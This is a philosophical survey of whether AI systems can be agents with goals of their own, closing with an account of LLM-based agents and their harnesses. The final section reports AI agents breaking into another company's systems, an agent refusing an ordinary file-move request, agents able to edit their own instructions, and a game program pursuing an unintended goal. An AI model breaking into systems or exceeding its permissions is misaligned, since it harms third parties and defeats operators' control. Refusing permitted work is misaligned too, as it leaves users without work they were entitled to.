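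Korsgaard accepts that dogs act. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she says that an animal's instincts supply the principles it acts on, whereas human beings have to choose theirs. Her demand is therefore a condition on rational action, and a machine that didn't meet it might still be an agent as a dog is.

### What a machine would need

| Account | What an artificial system would need | What would not be enough |
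|---|---|---|
| Davidson | States that work as a belief and a desire and cause the behaviour in the right way | Behaviour that happens to suit its goals |
| Anscombe | A grasp of what it is doing that leads it to do it | A record of what it has done |
| Frankfurt on action | Guidance of the behaviour by the system as a whole, while the behaviour is going on | A self-correcting part, like the mechanism that adjusts a pupil |
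| Frankfurt on persons | A desire about which of its desires should move it | Several goals, of which the strongest wins |
| Korsgaard on rational action | The ability to ask whether an impulse is a reason, and to act on the answer | Skill at getting what it already wants |

Davidson's requirement is explicitly about inner causes, and Frankfurt's account of action is about what controls the behaviour as it happens. The other requirements concern how the system knows its own behaviour or regards its own motives. None of them requires people to leave the system alone, and the insurance clerk whose manager reads every letter could meet them all.

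People do matter if they produce the movements themselves, as the boy with the strings does. A robot isn't walking either if its operator moves each joint by remote control. But an operator who only watches the robot, with a hand near the switch, produces none of its movements.

### Searching ahead with a model

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some machines may already act for reasons. He attributes this ability to reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

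A "model-free" learner, such as the Q-learner described earlier, stores one number for each action in each situation. A "model-based" learner separates two things: where each action is likely to lead, and how good it would be to get there. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares the first to knowing that a left turn leads to Cedar Street, and the second to knowing how desirable Cedar Street is. In the simplest case the learner works out the value of an action *a* in situation *s* like this:

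value of *a* = sum over outcomes *s′* of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*)

*T* is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and *R* is the reward for reaching it. When the learner looks further ahead, it adds the value of the best action available from each outcome.

Suppose a delivery robot calculates that a left turn has a 40 per cent chance of reaching Cedar Street, which is worth 10, and otherwise leads to a dead end worth nothing. A right turn always leads to a street worth 3. The left turn is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot turns left. If it then learns that roadworks have cut the value of Cedar Street to 5, the left turn is worth only 2, and the robot will turn right next time. A model-free robot that had stored "left 4, right 3" would keep turning left until further trips had lowered its stored value for left below 3.

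In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung sets out Butlin's argument that the robot acts for a reason. Given the robot's goal, the fact that the left turn may lead to Cedar Street counts in favour of turning left. The robot represents that fact and acts on it, and acting on such a fact is acting for a reason.

Psychologists use a similar test on animals. In one classic experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters later made them ill after they ate the same food somewhere else. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, they pressed it less. Pressing the lever had never made them ill, so they seem to have combined their knowledge that it produced the food with their new dislike of that food.

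Dung accepts that some machines choose in this way but denies that this amounts to acting for reasons in the traditional sense. He calls such choice goal-directed control, a more demanding form of goal pursuit than habit. He objects that parts of a person can do similar calculations without the person having a reason. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, her brain may represent several possible movements and their likely results. She can't reflect on these representations and isn't conscious of them, so they don't seem to be her reasons.

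The objection shows that calculating outcomes isn't always enough, but it doesn't clearly apply to the robot. The calculations about the cup aren't the person's reasons because she has reasons at another level, such as wanting some tea. The robot may have no reasons at another level. Butlin could say that this makes the search the robot's own reasoning, while Dung could say that it leaves nobody for the reasons to belong to.

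Dung proposes that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. To have beliefs, it needs information that it keeps separate from its wants, can combine in different ways, and can correct in light of new evidence. A model-based learner seems able to meet at least the first of these conditions, since the robot could keep its map when its destination changed. Dung thinks some present or near-future systems of this kind could conceivably have beliefs. The requirement to reflect on reasons is harder to meet.

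But he claims only that beliefs and reflection are jointly sufficient for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether there are other ways to do so. There probably are, since a toddler who drags a chair to the biscuit shelf seems to act for a reason, though she can't ask whether wanting a biscuit is a good one. If so, the robot's inability to reflect doesn't settle whether it acts for reasons. One would still need to show that its states are beliefs and that they belong to the robot rather than to a mechanism inside it.

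Some people think Butlin requires too much. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares model-free learners to people who act quickly and by habit, and argues that these learners also have a kind of intentionality. It acknowledges that other mental processes may contribute to a person's habitual action, while the typical machine just looks up what to do. That difference matters a good deal, because a man who brakes by habit at a red light could also explain why he does it, and could break the habit if the rules changed.

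### List's three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes beyond agency and gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and other intentional states make the difference to what it does.

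To establish the first, List starts from Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats its success as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

In List's view, the second condition follows from how we explain what agents do. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from. If the best explanation of what an AI system does has the same form, anyone who gives that explanation also assumes that the system had a choice.

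One difficulty is that a program may be deterministic, so that its exact state fixes what it does next. List replies that "possible" means different things at different levels of description. Suppose an AI agent wants to repair a program and believes that the fault is in one of two files. That description leaves open which file the agent will check first, even if a complete record of the computer's memory doesn't. List thinks that only what is possible at the level of the agent's beliefs and goals matters for choice.

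List tests for causal control by asking what would happen if the mental state were different. In his example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He would also raise it in similar circumstances if he had that intention, and he wouldn't raise it without the intention. His intention explains the movement better than the exact state of his neurons does, since many slightly different brain states would have produced the same vote. An AI system has control in this sense if its goals and representations at least sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level workings do.

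Researchers can look for evidence that an AI agent's beliefs causally control its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates what AI agents believe about simple grid worlds, using both their reports and their internal activity, and tracks which action they favour as they reason. Individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the favoured action. If this pattern proved general, it would count against causal control, though not decisively, because actions also depend on desires, and people too sometimes fail to act on their beliefs.

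List doesn't claim to have settled whether any existing system has free will, but the Finnish researcher Frank Martela does, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He applied the three conditions to two agents powered by language models and concluded that both agents meet them.

### Predictability and the critics

List disagrees with people who say that a machine becomes free, or becomes an agent, when its makers can no longer predict it. He doesn't like alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink at a restaurant, but he still chooses it. The more clearly someone acts for reasons, the easier it may be for people who know those reasons to predict her. Unpredictability isn't enough for freedom or agency either, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable but doesn't make choices.

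The first complaint about List's view is about his notion of possibility. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, imagines a woman called Afia who wants a drink of water. Her desire is compatible with several physical states of her brain and surroundings, some of which lead to her getting up and some to her staying put. But she is in just one of these states, and it leads to her getting up. Menges argues that, in an everyday sense, she couldn't have stayed put. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, likewise objects that List's approach doesn't address the traditional problem of free will.

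Menges writes about people, but an engineer can sometimes recreate Afia's situation with a deterministic program. The engineer can save the program's entire state, including whatever it uses to make "random" choices, and run it from there a hundred times with the same result. List can accept this and still say that the program's goals and beliefs left other actions open. That may be enough to explain the program's behaviour, but someone deciding whether it deserves blame might want more.

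The second complaint is that the conditions are too easy to meet. List anticipates it by discussing a chess computer, which considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best. He denies that the computer has free will, because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to the next. But such a rule exists for any deterministic program. List treats complex AI systems differently because a non-intentional explanation of them may be infeasible in practice. A modern chess program already comes close to this, since there are far too many positions for anyone to write out the rule. List also notes that if we need the program's objective function to state the rule, we may not have removed choice from the description. So it isn't clear that his test excludes the chess computer, and he accepts that the test probably includes companies.

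*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List's conditions are necessary for free will but describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to choose and adapt without human intervention in real time. It warns that calling this free will would let developers claim that the system made the decisions instead of them. It holds that real free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt.

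This criticism misdescribes List's view in one respect, because none of his conditions concerns human intervention. He also says that free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, so a developer couldn't escape blame just by citing his conditions. The worry about misuse is still reasonable, because many people will assume that a system with free will is morally responsible. The demand that a free agent be able to revise its ultimate goals is a stronger objection, since List's conditions wouldn't exclude a system that pursued one fixed goal with great ingenuity.

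### Whether intentional action needs consciousness

A being is conscious, in the sense at issue, if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Some philosophers think that a system without experiences couldn't act intentionally, however well it planned. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires or intentions, which are about things.
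2. A state can be about something only if it is conscious or suitably connected to consciousness.
3. So a being without consciousness can't act intentionally.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Defenders of that premise say that a map in a drawer is about Norway only because conscious people read it that way, and that the same is true of a machine's internal states. *AI Wellbeing* mentions the related idea that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences. Someone who believes that a bridge is unsafe, for instance, is disposed to feel uneasy on it. An opponent can reply that the robot's map differs from the one in the drawer because the robot itself uses it to get around and corrects it when a street turns out to be closed.

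Another argument for the same conclusion is that if an agent's reasons must be reasons for her, she may need to be able to bring them consciously to mind. Dung suggests that it might be enough for her to represent and assess them, without any experience, but he calls it an open question whether intentional action requires consciousness.

Unreflective actions seem to count against the argument. A driver on a familiar road changes gear while thinking about supper, and a typist doesn't consciously choose each key, yet both act for reasons. In the early 1990s neuroscientists studied a woman with brain damage who couldn't say which way a slot was turned, but who turned a card correctly as she posted it through. Her conscious perception of the slot can't have guided her hand.

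These cases show that an action can be intentional even when the agent isn't conscious of every movement or of what guides the action. But they don't show that a being with no consciousness at all could act intentionally, because the driver is awake and the woman knew she was posting a card.

Sleepwalkers would be a better test of whether intentional action needs consciousness if we knew what they experienced. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been asleep and acquitted him. His behaviour was complicated and apparently directed at something, so the acquittal fits the view that intentional action needs consciousness. But a sleepwalker may also be unable to respond to reasons, which would explain the verdict whether or not he was conscious. Some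 sleepwalkers later report having had experiences during the episode, so we can't be certain that they are unconscious.

List treats the two questions separately. He sees no contradiction in a being that makes choices but experiences nothing, or in one that has experiences but controls nothing. But we can describe such beings without contradiction even if they couldn't exist. Human cases can't settle whether they could, because the people we study are conscious even when a particular movement isn't. A machine that planned, revised its beliefs and weighed its reasons wouldn't settle the question either, since people who accept the second premise would deny that the machine had beliefs or reasons.

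## Whether a machine's goals are its own

A machine could plan well, revise its beliefs and weigh its options while still working towards something that somebody else wanted. This is perhaps the most common reason people give for accepting that AI agents are autonomous but denying that they are agents. A delivery robot, for example, finds its own way across town, but a company decided to make the delivery. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre made this argument about AI agents at the 2026 symposium on agency.

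The objection that a machine's goals are not its own can mean several things. Some biologists and philosophers think that only something that has to keep itself going can have goals of its own. Others object that a designer gave the machine its goals. One could also argue that a goal belongs to a system only if the system has something to lose, and that a program people can restart or copy has nothing to lose. One of these objections might fail for a particular machine while the others still hold.

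### The biological argument

Xabier Barandiaran, who proposed at the same symposium to call current AI intelligence without agency, had published a definition of agency with Di Paolo and Rohde in 2009. *Defining Agency* begins with the ordinary idea that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. The paper turns this idea into three conditions.

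The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. We can treat a table, a pen and a lamp as one "workplace", but only because it suits us. The parts of a clock hold together, yet what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people who want to know the time. Barandiaran and colleagues say that robots usually count as individuals only because observers draw their boundaries in these ways. They argue that an agent's identity can't depend on an observer, because the observer would also need an identity, which would depend on another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some things must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must, since people could mark themselves off and then draw the boundaries of machines.

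The condition of interactional asymmetry is that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues consider requiring the agent to supply the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. They also consider looking for statistical signs of influence, but someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in almost the same way. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

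rate of change of *S* = *F*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

rate of change of *E* = *G*(*S*, *E*), given *Q*

change in *p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the diver, *E* is the state of her surroundings, and *Q* is a set of conditions, such as whether there is rock under her feet. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetric between the diver and her surroundings. The equation for *p* applies only at certain moments. When the diver's legs push her off the rock, her own state changes one of the conditions, and gravity then pulls her down. If a gust had blown her off, the change would have come from *E*.

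The normativity condition requires a system to act by a norm that it generates itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremor, but the tremor isn't an attempt at anything. An agent can fail to meet its norm, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A standard that exists only in an onlooker's mind doesn't count, so Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system isn't a model of agency if it only optimises a function that somebody else has fixed.

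The table gives their verdicts on five cases and adds a robot vacuum cleaner, which they don't discuss.

| System | Marks itself off | Is a source of the interaction | Has a norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
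| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No | Arguably | No | No |

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by turning its flagella, long threads that work like propellers. It swims straight, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar is rising, so overall it drifts towards the sugar. The bacterium marks itself off from the water because its chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. It is a source of its interaction with the water because it spends its own energy on swimming and changes the timing of its tumbles. It also has a norm, since without food the reactions stop and the cell falls apart, which is a failure whether or not anyone observes it.

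A robot vacuum cleaner turns at walls and goes back over dirty patches, so it adjusts how it interacts with the floor. But a factory made its parts, and its owner replaces them. If it misses the corner behind the sofa, it fails by the owner's standard, and the failure has no effect on the machine.

The full definition makes the vacuum cleaner a slightly harder case. An individual, on that definition, is a network of processes in which each one depends on another and supports another, so that any of them would run down in isolation. Many robot vacuums drive back to a dock when the battery is low. Their driving depends on charging, and their charging depends on driving back, so there is a small loop of the right shape. Very little of the robot is at risk in it, though. A vacuum cleaner with a flat battery can spend a year in a cupboard and then carry on, whereas a starved bacterium comes apart.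 (Some bacteria can sit out bad years as spores with almost no metabolism, but a spore isn't swimming anywhere.)

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that AI systems meet all three conditions. He argues that a program that interacts with its environment must be able to distinguish itself from that environment, that it spends computing resources on the interaction, and that its programmers gave it a goal, such as keeping its errors low. With the last claim he concedes the point in dispute, because he himself explains that the system must generate the norm, and a goal written in by programmers doesn't meet that requirement.

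### Jaeger on imitation

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, draws a harsher conclusion from the same tradition in biology, that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even inside a robot. A living cell makes its own proteins, maintains the conditions in which they fold and fit together, and controls what crosses its membrane. Its basic goal is to go on doing this, and "nobody told it to do so". A program may select among tasks, but only because people supplied its instructions, data and objective. Jaeger thinks an algorithm can act only on behalf of an agent, so he recommends saying "algorithm" instead of "AI agent".

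One objection is that large language models have picked up abilities nobody programmed into them. Jaeger answers that people still set the model's task, even if it is as general as finding patterns in an enormous body of text to complete phrases.

He adds that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, whereas an organism has no such division. He also contrasts the "small world" of predefined data in which algorithms operate with the "large world" in which organisms live, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and where they have to work out what their problems are.

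Jaeger is right that programs and organisms are put together differently, but the differences count against machine agency only if agency requires what organisms have. His claim about small worlds is also weaker than it was, since AI agents now work from vague requests and search a web full of misleading pages. Jaeger could call this more mimicry, but then no behaviour could count against his view, and his argument would rest entirely on self-manufacture.

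Jaeger's remark about acting on someone's behalf does little to settle the question either. The insurance clerk writes letters on behalf of a company, but she is still the one writing them. Jaeger could say that this is because she is also a living thing with an underlying aim of her own, but that repeats the point about self-manufacture.

### Whether goals have to come from survival

None of this rules out artificial agents. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system doesn't have to be alive to be an agent, though being alive is enough, at least for organisms that have to regulate their interactions with their surroundings. They point to work on protocells, simple chemical systems that researchers can build in a laboratory and that maintain themselves in some of the ways a living cell does. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a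 biological laboratory.

A robot might also have goals of its own if it made and fitted its own spare parts, found its own power, and would break down permanently within days of stopping. Its failures would then be failures for the robot as well as for its owner. An AI agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would be a weaker case, because a copy on a disk would survive if the agent stopped paying.

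It isn't obvious, though, that survival is the only source of goals. Someone who plays chess by post wants to win, and winning does nothing to keep her alive. A hunger striker's goal works against her survival, yet it seems at least as much her own as her appetite. Jaeger says that organisms that sacrifice themselves usually do so to benefit their relatives. He allows that human suicide doesn't fit this pattern, but points out how much it takes to overcome the instinct to survive. A defender of his view could add that the hunger striker could not have formed her goal without first being a living thing with needs. That may be how goals arose on Earth, but it doesn't follow that they can't arise in another way.

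Barandiaran and colleagues don't think a system needs a metabolism to have goals of its own. They suggest that a pattern of behaviour might keep itself going much as a metabolism does. For example, if a man goes for the same walk every evening, the walk keeps the habit strong, and the habit gets him to walk again. If he misses a few weeks, the habit may die out, though he stays alive. Staying at home can therefore be a failure by the standard of the habit. In 2009 they saw an opportunity here for robots, but said it needed further work. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces agency upwards from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

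On the biological account, a machine would have goals of its own if its activity sustained the processes that produced it, whether those made up a body or a set of habits, and if those processes would break down without it. Programs that engineers keep running don't qualify. The account explains well why starving is bad for the bacterium and not just for a scientist who wanted it to live. It gives much less reason to think that the chess player's wish to win must have the same kind of basis.

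### The argument from design

Someone who thinks an agent need not be alive may still object that a machine's goals belong to its designers. Popa makes this objection in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She applies a loose version of the conditions in *Defining Agency*, grants AI systems a minimal sense of agency, and allows that a machine may behave as if it were following a goal. But she holds that the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the machine, and that the machine can set only sub-goals.

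Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to get help. It may have learned to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it. Even so, Popa argues that we can't explain its caution solely by how it works. The caution makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help.

She contrasts this with animals, which have survival and reproduction as goals even if they can't represent these goals. She thinks the contrast would hold even for artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might design them to reproduce because this takes fewer resources than making every generation from scratch, and the scientists' project would then explain why the offspring exist.

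In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) go further and deny that current AI has even basic agency, the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They think a bacterium has it because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They argue that machine-learning systems lack it because these systems work within the "rigid boundaries" of objectives that people set in advance, so their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". Formosa and colleagues allow that future machines might have basic agency, even without consciousness.

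The bacterium is an awkward example for Formosa and colleagues. It didn't choose to seek food, its genes determine how it swims, and it can't take up a different aim. If objectives fixed in advance ruled out basic agency, they would rule it out for the bacterium too. Formosa and colleagues could reasonably answer that the bacterium's objective serves the bacterium by helping to keep it alive. But that is the biological argument again, and it doesn't depend on whether somebody set the objective.

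They also object that language models rely on static data and can't learn from experience as it happens. This objection is about how engineers build particular systems. It wouldn't apply to a system that kept learning after its release, even if its designers had chosen its objective.

### Goals that no designer chose

The argument from design assumes that a machine's main goal is one its designers had in mind, but that isn't always so. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned from reward to play a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and went to the right-hand end anyway, still getting past the obstacles competently. It had apparently learned the goal of going right instead of the goal its designers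 intended, which was to collect the coin.

Popa discusses a somewhat similar case, in which a robot toy learns to amuse a child by running around the flat and eventually injures the child. She says that the robot served the human goal of entertainment but violated the human norm of safety, and that its designers should consider both. The game program likewise failed to do what its designers wanted, but that doesn't explain why it moved to the right, and the goal that best predicts its behaviour isn't one that any person had.

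This is a counterexample to the claim that people set all the top-level goals of machines, but it doesn't quite show that the program's goal was its own. A car with badly aligned wheels pulls to the left without anyone having chosen that, and pulling left isn't the car's goal. The case for the game program is stronger, because it found its way round obstacles to reach one place. It is hard to see what it would mean for that goal to belong to nobody. If a goal guided a man's behaviour and nobody else had it, we would call it his, however he came by it.

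"Whose goal is it?" can mean where the goal came from or whose behaviour it guides. Farmers bred border collies for herding because they wanted to move their sheep, which is why there are dogs that love to herd. But when a collie slips out to round up the neighbour's ducks, it is doing what it wants, even though no farmer wants it done. The collie's goal is its own even though it originated in the farmers' purpose.

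The same distinction helps with people, whose goals also come from elsewhere, as Jeff Sebo pointed out at the symposium. Popa can reply that evolution isn't a person, so nobody else owns the goals it gave us. But suppose that chemists built a bacterium to clean up an oil spill, and it was molecule for molecule the same as one from a pond. The two would swim and starve in the same way. Popa's view seems to imply that survival is a goal of the pond bacterium, while the other has only the chemists' goals. That makes sense as an answer to who is responsible for the clean-up, and responsibility is her main concern, but it is much less plausible as a difference between the bacteria.

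Upbringing is closer to design, because parents have intentions. A couple may have a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, and may raise her to love farming. If she grows up loving it, the love is hers, even though her parents intended it. Most people would doubt this only if they learned that her parents had used a more sinister method.

### The manipulation argument

The Finnish philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä build a more careful argument about design on that hesitation in "Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents" (2019), using the American philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. Mele imagines two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth has other interests until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth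 wakes up as devoted as Ann and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge values for herself and left her unable to shed the new ones.

Applied to robots, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person isn't autonomous with respect to values that others gave her by bypassing her own judgement, if she can't give them up.
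2. Engineers give a robot its values in a relevantly similar way.
3. So a robot isn't autonomous with respect to its values, even if it has every capacity that moral agency requires.

The conclusion applies to self-government, not to minimal agency. The morning after the brainwashing, Beth writes papers on purpose, so a robot with a similar history could still be acting.

Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation, because training and feedback impose "values" that the systems can't critically revise. This likens programming to a bad upbringing, which raises the question of how programming differs from a good one.

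A teacher who gives reasons works through her pupil's judgement, and the pupil can argue back. An engineer who writes "obey the operator" into a program does nothing like this. But early upbringing often doesn't work through the child's judgement either. A two-year-old learns to share because adults praise her when she does and scold her when she doesn't, long before she can judge whether sharing is a good idea. A defender of the argument can say that her parents bypassed nothing, because she couldn't yet judge values. But the same is true of a robot's first programming, since before it there was no robot to do any judging. So whether judgement was bypassed doesn't distinguish the robot from the toddler.

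The child may drop what her parents taught her when she grows up, while the robot may be unable to drop anything. Where this difference exists, it concerns what the robot can do now, so it doesn't support Hakli and Mäkelä's view that history should count against even a robot with all the right capacities.

Another possible difference is that engineers aim at a precise result. In a later example of Mele's that tests this, a goddess puts together a fertilised egg so exactly that the man it becomes will do a particular thing thirty years later. A second man, who came from an identical egg by the usual route, does the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether the goddess's plan affects the first man's freedom. Those who think it has no effect have no reason to treat the engineer's plan differently.

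The manipulation argument works better against retraining a machine that can already judge its values than against making one. If engineers changed such a machine's values overnight while it was switched off, that would be very close to what happened to Beth.

The test for whether a machine has its own goals depends on which version of the argument from design we accept. On Popa's version, it is hard to see how a designed machine could ever pass, since any goal it set for itself would be a sub-goal of the designers' project. Formosa and colleagues allow that a machine could. To have basic agency, it would have to pursue and adapt its aims as a bacterium does. To be fully autonomous, it would have to set its own goals, reflect on its values and revise them, and have worthwhile options. Their example of someone without such options, borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a man in a pit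 whose only choice is whether to drink his drop of water now or later. Under the manipulation argument, a machine could have its own goals if it had examined the values it started with and could give them up for reasons.

### The argument from continuity

A machine might have goals that no designer chose and still have nothing at stake in reaching them. Peter Kahl develops this idea in *How continuity distinguishes autonomy from agency in agentic AI*, forthcoming in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. He doesn't object to engineers calling software "agentic" because it carries out tasks by itself, but he denies that such software has agency in the sense that matters for responsibility, authority and governance.

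Kahl argues that agency in that sense is a response to "continuity pressure", the need to keep a single standpoint for judging what matters across futures that exclude one another. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job in Lima and a job in Oslo. She can't take both and must live with her choice, so she has to settle what matters more to her. If an AI agent faces two options, though, an engineer may be able to save its state, run it both ways and keep the better result. The agent may be very good at planning either course, but Kahl holds that planning and optimising presuppose a unified standpoint for evaluating outcomes and can't create one.

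In an earlier version of the paper, Kahl listed three features that go with this lack of authority: people can reset the system, people can replace it with another, or someone outside it sets its standards. The abstract of the later version mentions only the outside standards. His point about outside standards is close to the argument from design, and it would apply even to a machine that nobody could reset. The appeal to continuity adds the claim that a system has nothing at stake if people can replace, copy or reset it.

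Being replaceable seems irrelevant. A supermarket could replace a cashier tomorrow, and she would still have a great deal to lose. Copying is stranger but not clearly different. If someone made an exact copy of the woman with the job offers, one could go to Lima and the other to Oslo. Each would have one life to lead and would mind if it went badly.

Resetting is the more serious worry because it erases whatever the system has gone through. The nearest human case is a person with severe amnesia. Kent Cochrane, a Canadian, had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that left him unable to remember any event in his life, including what had happened a few minutes earlier. He couldn't imagine future events either. In a 2012 study, psychologists asked him to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. He discounted the later rewards about as steeply and consistently as other people did.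 He had preferences about a future he couldn't picture, so having goals doesn't depend on remembering one's past.

A defender of the argument can fairly say that much of Cochrane continued. He kept his general knowledge, and he had a body that could fall ill and would one day die. Nobody could restore him from a backup. The case therefore shows only that memory of events isn't the kind of continuity that matters.

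Suppose a mountaineer had a backup, so that if she fell, doctors could return her to exactly the state she was in at breakfast. She would probably take more risks, but she would still want to reach the top, and she would still look for another route if ice blocked the first. Being able to undo a failure makes it less serious without taking the goal away. A goal also doesn't have to concern one's own future. A dying man who leaves money for his grandchildren's schooling wants them to have it, although he knows he won't be there.

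Kahl could accept all this, because his claim is about responsibility and authority, where it is easier to defend. We can hold someone to a promise only if they are still around to keep it, and it would be odd to make a contract with a system whose owner might replace it with last week's copy tonight. But this gives no reason to deny that the system pursues goals in the meantime.

Resetting a machine is also not always easy. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, considers AI agents that run for long periods, store memories and adapt as they go. Such an agent can change in its original training, its later training in how to behave, its account of itself, its memory, and its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Tallam argues that these agents are harder to govern when changes come quickly, affect a lot of what follows and are difficult to reverse. An engineer could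 still load an old copy, but it would lack what the agent had since learned, and loading it wouldn't undo what the agent had already done.

A machine would come closer to Kahl's standard if its choices closed off alternatives for it, as the move to Oslo closes off Lima. It would also need to help set the standards by which it judges outcomes. Kahl says in another paper that current systems don't help shape such standards. A space probe that had lost radio contact with Earth, with no twin and no backup, couldn't escape the consequences of its choices. But if engineers had decided before launch what counts as a good observation, the probe would still be judging by their standards after losing contact.

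## How far current AI agents meet these requirements

Philosophers have mostly tested their accounts of agency on thermostats, mice and chess programs. The systems behind the popular argument are more complicated. An AI agent built on a language model writes plans, uses software tools, keeps notes and may work on one task for days. It also has several parts, and under a given account of agency, only some of them might count as agents.

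### The parts of an AI agent

A current AI agent is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it should continue. The model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model does nothing between requests and carries nothing over from one to the next.

An ordinary program, often called a harness, turns the model into an AI agent by calling it over and over. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow:

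1. The harness puts together a text that contains the agent's standing instructions, the request and a description of each tool the agent may use.
2. The model continues the text. It may write out some reasoning and then ask for a tool, for instance to open a log file.
3. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

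The model picks the file but can't open it. The harness can open any file but doesn't pick one.

Memory and scheduled prompts let an agent keep working for longer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had its own simulated computer, an email account and access to a chat server. Text files held its instructions, its personality, facts about its owner and notes on past events, and the harness included the main files in the model's context at every turn. The agent could edit all these files, including its own instructions. By default, the harness also prompted it every half hour to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention.

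### Which part would be the agent

The model is a poor candidate for the agent, although people often say that "the model" did something. Two of the six agents, Doug and Mira, both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. If the model were the agent, a single agent would have both refused and granted the same request.

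A model's behavior also depends heavily on its harness and instructions. After an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would do such things. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. People also behave differently under different managers, so this doesn't prove that the model isn't the agent. But anyone who says that a model has a certain goal should specify the harness and instructions under which it has that goal.

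Another candidate for the agent is the character that the model portrays. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. The helpful assistant would then be no more of an agent than Hamlet is. This view is a useful reason not to take a chatbot literally when it says it is lonely, but it is less useful once the system has tools. An actor who takes real silver while playing a burglar has still taken it, and a system playing a role can likewise delete real files. If the character isn't an agent, we still have to ask what is producing the text and deleting the files.

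The most plausible candidate for agency is the whole running system, which includes the model, the harness, and the text and notes they have built up on a particular task. Only the whole system tries something, finds out what happened and tries something else. It is also the kind of thing that could meet Frankfurt's requirement that the agent as a whole guide its behaviour.

The boundaries of such an agent are unclear, though. One of the six agents read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and started posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) call the unity of the "self" in AI agents an unsolved problem. The problem may not rule out agency, since a kitten that chases its own tail seems unsure where its body ends but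 is still clearly pursuing something.

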